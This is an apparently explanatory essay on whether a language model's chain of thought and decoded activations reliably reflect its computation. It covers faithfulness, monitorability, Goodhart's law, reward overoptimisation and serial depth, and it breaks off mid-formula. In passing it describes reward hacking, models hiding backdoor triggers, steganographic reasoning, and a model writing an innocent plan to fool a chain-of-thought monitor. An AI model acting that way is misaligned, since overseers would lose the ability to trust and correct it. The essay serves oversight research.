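# Can a Readable Intermediate State Stand In for an AI System's Computation? Proxy Failure and the Evidence

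## What a readable intermediate state is and what it is trusted to show

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It performs billions of arithmetic operations between a user's question and its answer, and nobody can follow them by eye. Many systems also produce something readable along the way. The best-known example is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer or action, which may be a few lines of working for a sum or pages of planning for a program that edits software. Researchers can also derive labels and short descriptions from the numbers inside the network. Developers, auditors and users treat these readable intermediate states as a proxy for a computation they cannot inspect. Whether the proxy is reliable depends on what the state does inside the machine and on what the reader wants to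 learn from it.

### From tokens to activations and back

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the computation starts from those vectors.

Nearly all leading systems use a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to every position in the text from the positions before it, and another operation then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors and passes them to the next layer. The numbers produced in this process are called activations. The network computes them anew for every input, while its weights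 are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token.

The program then appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as a formula. If S(0) is the user's input, M the network and ⊕ the act of joining a token to the end of a sequence, then

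S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)).

The chain of thought is the tokens that the loop produces before the answer. The network generates them by the same mechanism as the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the hypotenuse is therefore 13, and that the perimeter is 30. Once "13" is in the text, every later run of the network receives it as input.

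Users first got models to write out their working with prompts like "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and adjusts the weights to make them more frequent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training treats the chain of thought much as it treats activations. Nobody grades the text itself, and training changes it only through its contribution to rewarded answers.

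Levy and colleagues stress that only the tokens carry over from one run of the network to the next. In practice, software saves time by storing some activations from earlier positions in a key-value cache, but the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. A person who reads the tokens still does not see the activations themselves. Attention gives each new position access to activations at earlier positions, and these can hold intermediate results that the text does not express.

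### Written text and decoded labels

Readers often see a summary or explanation of a model's reasoning rather than the raw chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, order what an observer may see by its distance from the computation: the activations, the raw chain of thought, a summary that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation in the final response. A summary can leave out hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the reasoning was, and it can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Releasing only summaries also limits research. When OpenAI's Guan, Wang and colleagues compared the chains of thought of different companies' models in *Monitoring Monitorability*, they left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series because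 outsiders could obtain only summaries.

Decoded states come from the model's activations. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from them. Li and colleagues took 200 model-written analyses of computer code and fed each one back through the model. They averaged the activations at each layer over the first 256 tokens of reasoning, then trained probes to predict from the averages whether the analysis contained a given step, such as naming a vulnerability. Another tool, the logit lens, applies the network's last operation to a vector from a middle layer and shows which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. Some researchers train a second language model to take activations as input and describe them in a sentence. The reader then also depends on the second model, which can write a fluent sentence even when the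 activations don't support it.

A model takes the tokens it writes as input to later steps, but it does not take in the labels that researchers decode from its activations, so erasing a label leaves the answer unchanged. To test whether a label is related to the answer, a researcher has to alter the activations it was decoded from. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may carry a lot of information it doesn't use to produce the answer.

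### Legible, load-bearing, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is the easiest of these properties to assess. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text a person can follow throughout. A text can score 4 even if its reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the answer. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains every step that a reader with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

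A state is load-bearing when the answer causally depends on it. Barez and colleagues propose testing a single statement by replacing it with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant to it. They add that a text can pass such a test and still leave out other steps that mattered.

Faithfulness is how accurately the state reports what produced the answer, but researchers define it differently. Li and colleagues require that the activations encode the content of a written step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Barez and colleagues require that the reasoning be causally relevant, disclose all the relevant causes, and be sound. Soundness is an odd requirement for a report, and it is better to judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the accuracy of the account. A model that picks an option at random and writes that it did so has accurately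 described a poor procedure. Emmons and colleagues would give that text full marks for coverage because it is transparent.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways that text can come to be unfaithful. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has already settled on its answer and the text supplies a justification. In scaffolding, the model needs the extra runs of the network that writing makes possible, but the words do not describe what those runs compute. In steganography, the choice or order of words carries content that an ordinary reader cannot see. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require a full reading of the internal computation to compare with the text.

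Monitorability is a narrower concept that avoids that difficulty. Guan and colleagues define it as the ability of a monitor, the person or program reading the text, to accurately predict a specified property of a system's actions. It therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. For example, a faithful chain of thought in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French. Li and colleagues add that the monitor must do better than a simple baseline on cases it has not seen.

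An invented example shows how a state can have some of these properties without the others. A company caps hotels at £200 a night and uses a language model to check expense claims. A director claims £720 for three nights. The model writes a few words and approves the claim. An auditor reads those words to learn whether the director's rank influenced the decision. In every version below, it did.

| What the model does | Legible | Load-bearing | Faithful | Monitorable for the influence of rank |
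|---|---|---|---|---|
| It approves anything a director submits. It writes "a trade fair had pushed up prices", as it also does when it approves claims from junior staff. Deleting the line changes nothing. | Yes | No | No | No |
| It does the same, but writes the line about the trade fair only for directors. | Yes | No | No | Yes, for a monitor that has learnt the pattern |
| It applies a secret limit of £250 to directors and needs the written sum "720 / 3 = 240" to compare the price with that limit. | Yes | Yes | No, since it omits a decisive cause | No |
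| It writes "720/3 240 dir lim250 ok", and the decision depends on every item. | Barely | Yes | Yes | Only for a monitor that knows the shorthand |

The auditor could see at once from the written sum that the model had approved a price above the cap, but could not use it to detect the influence of rank. Monitorability must always be defined for a specific property, because a text can be monitorable for one property but not another.

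### What the state may stand in for

The most ambitious demand is that the text represent the full computation, and no chain of thought meets it. Barez and colleagues explain that a transformer works along many pathways in parallel, so a single line of prose can describe only some of them at best. Korbak and colleagues concede this but note that the activations at any one layer are just as incomplete.

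Often a reader wants to know only what caused one answer. An engineer investigating a car's mistake needs to know which factor made the difference, not every multiplication. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who relied on that chain of thought would look for the fault in the wrong place.

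A single incriminating passage may be enough to detect an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" as they exploited flaws in their training tasks. But harmless-looking text is poor evidence that nothing is wrong when a model can do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations.

Predicting a model's future behaviour requires more than explaining one answer, because the reasons behind that answer must also apply to new inputs. Korbak and colleagues hope that reasoning text will reveal a model's goals before it takes any harmful action. But an accurate account of one decision can be a poor guide to later decisions if they have other causes.

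The same text may also be used to check an answer, which is a different activity from all of these. A proof's validity does not depend on what produced it. Barez and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that copies its answer from similar cases in its training data and then writes out textbook medical reasons. Those reasons may well help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but the doctor could not tell from them that the model is likely to fail on a patient who merely resembles the earlier cases.

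### How researchers regard the chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that the chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. In response to the defence that a plausible explanation is a useful proxy even when it is unfaithful, they grant that such text can help a doctor or a lawyer, but argue that it leads people to trust it too much where the true cause matters and can hide a systematic bias. They would still use the chain of thought to communicate, but want causal tests before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

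In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that a common test behind such verdicts does not distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. They argue that turning a distributed computation into linear prose always loses something, and that an omission does not by itself make the account false. Barez and colleagues also say that a text need not match the computation one to one, so the dispute is about how much a text may leave out, and for which use.

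Levy and colleagues think that "explanation" is the wrong starting point for the discussion. They compare the model to a person who works on a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word in each interval. The person writes the words to continue the work, not to inform a visitor. They illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, …), in which each new term is a sum of products of the earlier ones: C(n) = C(0)C(n−1) + C(1)C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)C(0). A program needs all the earlier terms to calculate 42, but the list of terms does not show the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work equally well, but its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about every one.

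This proves that a text can be useful to the model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that language models use such codes. Levy and colleagues allow that training on vast amounts of human writing may lead a model to use words in their ordinary sense, and that an elaborate code might require extra computation. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case on the same tendency, which they call a natural language prior. Levy and colleagues also say without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite show only that it is unreliable.

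Guan and colleagues consider the argument about faithfulness largely irrelevant. Every observation of a system is partial, they say, and for most practical purposes a monitor only needs to be able to identify the property of interest. Davies and Bearman disagree, at least nominally. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions: the chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the text must add something to what the actions alone reveal. The disagreement narrows once the property is specified. A monitor that looks for sabotage doesn't need a true account of the model's arithmetic. But if the text misleads about the sabotage itself, the monitor can rely only on incidental patterns, like the excuse about the trade fair, which stop being useful when the model's habits change.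 Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, nor the reverse, and that anyone who makes a claim should state which of them they tested.

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, call the chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but see two reasons why it may still work. On hard tasks a model may need to write its reasoning down, and on easier ones it may tend to do so anyway, although they consider that tendency much less dependable. Yoshua Bengio signed both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues. The two are compatible because they address different questions, the first being whether the text can serve as an additional layer of safety and the second whether it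 explains how the model reached its answer.

The fragility comes from how developers build and train models. One danger is a design that does more of the reasoning in activations. Davies and Bearman record that OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Press reports said that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The other dangers that Korbak and colleagues list come from training. Larger-scale reinforcement learning may let the chain of thought drift away from ordinary English, since it rewards only results. Developers may reward or penalise the text directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive. They may also change it unintentionally by training the model to give pleasing answers, because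 the same weights produce the reasoning. In these cases the text changes because someone is optimising it or something close to it. This falls under Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

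## How proxies fail when they are acted on

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government may notice that some quantity of financial assets moves with the economy and start to control that quantity. Banks and traders then change how they do business, and the old relationship breaks down. The psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar worry about social statistics such as test scores. He argued that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

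The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. This wording allows no exceptions, so it is stronger than Goodhart's original, which described only a tendency. The mathematics supports the weaker claim, because some proxies remain useful under heavy optimisation pressure while others become worthless or harmful.

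### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that one mechanism, which it calls proxy failure, underlies these laws and their relatives in management, ecology and machine learning. The term covers partial divergence between proxy and goal as well as complete breakdown. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead, and residents brought in thousands. Soon people noticed tailless rats running about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged.

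The account has four roles. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback. In Hanoi, this was the colonial government. The goal is the state the regulator seeks, here a smaller rat population. The agents are whatever the feedback acts on, here the residents. The proxy is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, here the number of rat tails. None of these roles requires a conscious mind. John and colleagues treat peahens choosing mates as regulators, and in their analysis of addiction the agents are representations in the brain that compete for attention and time.

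John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator usually can't reward the goal itself, even though that would be better than rewarding a proxy. First, it may be unable to observe the goal, a limit they call restricted legibility. Nobody could run a continuous census of rats, and even a perfect census would not show whom to pay. Second, the regulator cannot predict the future well enough to build a proxy that holds in every circumstance. Third, to choose consistently it has to rank its options on a single scale, which means compressing a great deal of information into one number. Anyone who oversees a language model faces the same limits, because there are too many activations to follow, the future inputs are unknown, and someone has to approve or reject the system.

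According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents face consequences that depend on it and the system also contains ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. The bounty, for example, paid the same for a farmed rat's tail as for a wild rat's, although only catching wild rats reduced the rat population. John and colleagues observe that actions which serve only the proxy often seem to require fewer resources than actions which also serve the goal. They suspect that more complex systems contain more such shortcuts, but concede that nobody has tested this rigorously.

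The rat farmers cheated deliberately, but a proxy can also fail when no one intends to cheat. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns must race to the pouch. In 1920, one observer watched eighteen newborn opossums compete for thirteen teats. Speed in this race is a proxy for health, and marsupials are now born with exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that has grown evenly. The race selected variants that did better on the proxy. Reinforcement learning is similar in that a shortcut that earns a reward becomes more frequent.

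Proxy failure can be limited if the regulator itself faces selection, because bad proxies then threaten its survival. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things loses money and may go bankrupt, while a public institution can keep a bad metric for decades. The regulator can also weaken the incentive. In economic models of pay, rewards for measured performance should be smaller when employees can distort the measure, and John and colleagues think this is why so many firms pay fixed wages.

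Other restraints come from the signal itself. Biologists call a signal an index when its causal tie to the underlying quality is so close that an animal cannot fake it. The nearest counterpart in a language model would be a load-bearing chain of thought, meaning text the model needs in order to reach its answer. Such ties are hard to confirm, even in biology. Many researchers regard the red and orange pigments of male birds and fish as reliable signs of fitness. But some male fish make a different pigment that may take fewer resources to produce, some male birds have feather structures that look more colourful without more pigment, and females cannot always tell the difference.

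A proxy can also stay informative when it inflates. If every teacher raises every grade by the same amount, the ranking of the students is unchanged, and employers who know about the increase can ask for higher grades. Similarly, if training made a model's chain of thought express more doubt on every question, a recalibrated monitor could still use the text to find the questions on which the model was least sure.

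### Four ways for a proxy to fail

John and colleagues explain when pressure arises. Manheim and Garrabrant classify its effects on the relationship between proxy and goal into four variants.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of proxy failure. An imperfect proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a company tests fifty versions of a model for how often the chain of thought mentions a decisive influence, and releases the version with the best result. That version is probably better than average, but luck probably also raised its score, and it would tend to score lower on a second test.

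In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. One cause is a proxy that is too simple but fits the ordinary range. A monitor may learn from typical texts that longer working goes with fuller disclosure, and then give its highest score to a far longer text that is mostly padding. Another cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reports wind speeds above its design limit. For a chain of thought, the equivalent could be a change in how difficult a task is for the model. On hard problems, a model may depend on what it writes, so that its text tracks its working. If a developer then rewards brevity until the model learns to solve the same problems without writing, the text no longer tracks the working.

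Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes on the system in a way that breaks the causal path between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades does not improve their learning. Similarly, a provider that rewrites a tangled chain of thought as a tidy summary makes it more legible without changing the computation. In a subtler case, the proxy and the goal share a cause. If training on candid human writing makes a model both mention its influences and use clear headings, headings will correlate with candour, but instructing the model to use headings will not make it more candid.

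In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own causes the collapse. The agent may exploit a metric that it knows the regulator will use, which is close to what Campbell described. Or the regulator may create the problem by offering an incentive, as the officials in Hanoi did. If a model pursued a forbidden aim and had learnt that a monitor reads its text, it could write an innocent plan and carry out a different one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a related finding that training meant to remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) can instead teach the model to hide the trigger.

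The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that its regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a strong one, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, and in the regressional case the regularity doesn't change. The selector has only moved to a part of the range where the noise matters more.

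### The goal plus an error

Let M be the proxy score and G the value of the goal, with

M = G + error.

Suppose that G and the error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. One case scores 3. Since G and the error have identical distributions, each accounts on average for half of the total, and the expected value of G is 1.5. For normal distributions with mean 0 and any variances, the rule is

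expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

If the error's variance is only a quarter of the goal's, a score of 3 implies an expected G of 2.4. Anyone who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to discount the score in this way, which is why *Embedded Agency* says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat.

When G and the error have equal variances, the correlation between M and G is about 0.71 over all cases. Among the top 1 per cent of scores it is only about 0.30, because these scores are so close together that they are little help in identifying the best of the selected cases. Selecting on M was still worthwhile, since the expected G in this group is about 1.9, compared with an average of 0 over all cases. When the error is small, the correlation falls extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the standard deviation of the error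 is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation stays high until the selection is stricter than roughly one case in 10²¹.

How much selecting for high proxy scores improves the goal depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, raising the selection threshold increases the expected goal value at first and then stops helping. With an average error of 0.1, the expected goal value levels off at about 0.9.

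The problem is worse when errors follow a heavier-tailed distribution such as a power law, where extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5 and only cases scoring above 2 are kept, a case with G = 1 passes if its error exceeds 1, while a case with G = 0 passes if its error exceeds 2. The good case is then 5.7 times as likely to pass. If the threshold is raised to 100, the errors must exceed 99 and 100, so the good case is only about 1.03 times as likely to pass and selection is little better than a random draw.

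Before that point, the proxy starts to score bad cases higher than good ones on average. With power-law errors, the higher a threshold is, the further the errors above it exceed it on average. A bad case needs a larger error to pass, so it overshoots by more. With the threshold at 2, cases with G = 0 that pass have an average score of 3.33, and those with G = 1 have an average of 2.67, so picking the highest scores from this group would favour the bad cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning about heavy-tailed errors from such examples. Even a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99 should not be used to pick fewer than the top 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

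These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and sort the possible outcomes into four classes. Their definition of "strong" is narrower than the earlier one, which covers any case where the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

| Outcome | As the proxy score rises without limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
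| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error of smaller variance |
| Weak | The expected goal value stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The expected goal value falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal value is lowest |

In the example of the strong outcome, a lighter tail on the error makes the goal value collapse faster, which reverses the earlier pattern. The collapse comes from the link between large errors and low goal values. Such a link is plausible for a monitor that reads reasoning. If a text earns a good score because it conceals a bad motive, the error is large because the goal value is low. None of the work discussed here measures the tails of this error for chains of thought, so we know from the theorems what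 matters, but not which row applies.

### Reward models

Language models made it possible to measure how a proxy fails. To train a model on human preferences, developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and its failure under this optimisation is called overoptimisation.

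In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to avoid the cost of collecting human labels. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and checked the results with the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, without changing the language model's weights.

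In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

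where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers the true score. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

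Gao and colleagues interpreted the curve using the four variants of Goodhart's law. They connected α with regressional Goodhart, since selecting on noise makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. But normally distributed error cannot make the true score fall as the proxy score rises. They attributed the fall, and the β term, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised responses no longer resembled those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects from models of that period, and they warned that their laws might break down once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their set-up also could not show errors in human judgements, because the gold model was correct by definition.

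Much of the later work examines how far a developer can safely optimise a proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a common precaution, which is to penalise a model's KL divergence from the original model during training. They proved that if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, some models get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and are no better than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty can make the goal value arbitrarily high. The rewards from two open reward models looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the goal, so the second result may not apply.

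Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log N, K),

where N is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log N, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks harm. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Taken literally, the formula requires N to grow to its fourth power for the gain to double, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The law fitted their measurements closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent, but their labels too came from a model rather than from people.

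Other remedies have had mixed results. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each round. It also reports that reward models that write out reasoning before scoring a response are not necessarily more robust to optimisation. The effect of capability is unclear. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites other experiments in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, with higher proxy scores and lower true ones.

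### Who plays which role when someone reads an AI system

How the four roles apply to the invented auditor of the expense claims depends on what happens after the auditor has read the text.

| Role | The auditor only reads | The company rewards or penalises the text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The auditor, who gives no feedback | The company, through its training procedure |
| Goal | To know whether rank influenced the decision | A model that rank does not influence, and text that would reveal it if it did |
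| Proxy | What the text says about rank | The score that a monitor gives the text |
| Agent | None, since nothing changes in response | The model, or the competing ways of deciding and writing that training can strengthen |

While the auditor only reads the text, the first of John and colleagues' two conditions is not met. The text may be badly misleading, but reading it does not make it more so. Once the model is penalised whenever the text mentions rank, it can avoid the penalty either by no longer favouring directors or by still favouring them without writing about it. Both avoid the penalty equally well, so the model can now score well without meeting the goal.

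Many real situations fall between these columns. A company might sample twenty chains of thought and act on the one its monitor scores highest, discard runs that the monitor flags, or choose between two suppliers by how readable their models' reasoning is. In each case, the company selects on the proxy without changing the model's weights. The best-of-n experiments show that such selection alone can lower the true score.

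Decoded labels raise a different difficulty, because the network never receives them and so cannot respond to them. A commentary published with John and colleagues' article raises the same problem for reductionist science in general. It casts researchers as regulators, the objects they study as agents, and some lower-level component as the proxy for a complex phenomenon. These roles fit drug discovery well, where firms select molecules by how strongly they bind to a target protein, hoping that this predicts an effect on patients. By the commentary's count, only 9.4 per cent of approved small-molecule drugs came from this approach. But a neuroscientist who studies single neurons to understand behaviour does not reward the neurons for anything, and the commentary admits that the source of pressure is hard to identify in such cases.

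It suggests that the researchers may be the agents instead, with reductionism as the regulator. This version also applies to interpretability. If reviewers and readers prefer labels that make sense, researchers will publish the methods that produce them, and the published labels may become more plausible without becoming more accurate. The pressure then affects the choice of method without changing the network.

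Another commentator objects that the account is not fully general because it uses the language of goals and agents for processes that have neither. Whether something counts as a failure depends on perspective. Addiction is a failure for the person but normal operation for the dopamine system. The commentator proposes a more basic description, in which a signal couples two adaptive systems and each adjusts to the other. Under this description, an inaccurate signal would not by itself be a proxy failure.

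The point about perspective is useful for AI, because text that satisfies the monitor counts as a complete success under the reward even if the bias persists. The requirement of two adapting systems seems too strict, though, because performance on the goal still declines in best-of-n sampling, where the language model does not adapt. John and colleagues' wider condition, that someone rewards or selects on the proxy, covers this case.

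### Mismatch before pressure and divergence under it

A readable state can therefore be wrong in two ways. Initial mismatch is a difference between the state and the computation that exists before anyone acts on the state. Divergence under pressure is a gap that appears or widens once someone rewards, penalises or selects on the state. Suppose the auditor checks a thousand ordinary claims by changing only the claimant's rank, and finds that the text omits rank in 20 per cent of the cases where rank changed the outcome. That 20 per cent is initial mismatch. If the company then penalises every mention of favouritism and the figure rises to 60 per cent, the additional 40 percentage points are divergence.

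Selection on noise is a borderline case of this failure. In the normal model, a score of 3 implies an expected goal value of 1.5 both before and after selection. The selected cases disappoint only someone who took the score at face value, and data from before the selection are enough to correct it. Training that changes what an AI model writes also changes the error in the score. The relationship in the old data then no longer holds, so any correction calculated from that data will be wrong.

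The size of the initial mismatch between a proxy and its goal does not reliably predict what will happen when the proxy is optimized. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a company choosing a recommendation algorithm by a measure that underestimates how hooked users get on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated with users' real satisfaction at 0.8. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on real satisfaction, where the best candidate scored 56,539. Conversely, a very inaccurate text need not get any worse if nothing depends on it. Researchers on reward models have made a similar distinction for some time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several evaluations separate a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples from the performance of the model trained against it.

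The two problems also call for different evidence. A researcher can find an initial mismatch by testing a single model, for example by changing an input and checking whether the text reports its influence. To find divergence, the researcher must run the same test before and after the pressure is applied, preferably with a comparison model that had the same training without that pressure. A single test of a finished commercial model measures only the total gap. It cannot separate the initial mismatch from what training added, because the developer has already optimised the model in many ways, some of which may have affected the text indirectly.

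## When a computation has to pass through the written text

The best theoretical reason to trust a chain of thought is that a model cannot do some tasks without it. A transformer performs only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. If a task needs a longer sequence, with each step depending on the one before, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. Korbak and colleagues rest much of their case for monitoring on this point. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses the limit on sequential operations as a quantity that researchers can calculate from a model's design.

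### The limit on a single pass

Inside a transformer, results move up from one layer to the next, and attention carries them to later positions in the text, but they never move down to a lower layer. Layers 61 and above can use a result from layer 60, both at the same position and at later ones. Layer 1 can receive it only after the network finishes the pass and writes a token. Caching activations doesn't change this, because only higher layers can use a cached result from layer 60.

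*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, illustrates the consequence with round numbers. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 dependent steps and the model has 100 layers, each performing one step. One pass completes at most 100 steps, so the plan takes at least 10 passes. After each of the first nine, the model must carry its work forward through the text. A token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. An arbitrary 20-digit number takes about 66 bits, so the model must write at least four tokens to bring it back to layer 1.

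Some tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence can be done in a few parallel rounds. Suppose a ball is under one of several cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. Following the ball takes 1,000 steps. But a machine working in parallel could combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then combine those results in pairs, and have the overall effect after ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers on problems of this kind. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track such a state through inputs of every length, or determine whether a path links two points in a network. It can do both if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. When a task needs layers in proportion to that logarithm, doubling them squares the length of input the model can handle, so a few more layers can replace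 many written steps.

The argument therefore applies only to tasks whose serial steps cannot be shortened by working in parallel. Complexity theorists believe that such tasks exist but have not proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. This is encouraging for oversight, since plans are the most useful thing for a monitor to see. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, expect that a plot to take power or to set up an unauthorised copy of a model would need a lot of serial thought. They concede that a model can do some harmful things without it. Favouring a director's expense claim, for instance, takes very little serial thought.

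### Opaque serial depth

The obvious way to measure depth is to count layers, but engineers have no fixed rule for what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead, a concept from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a function down into simple operations called gates. Their gates either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a well-behaved function to one number. The depth of a network f is

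Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path through C),

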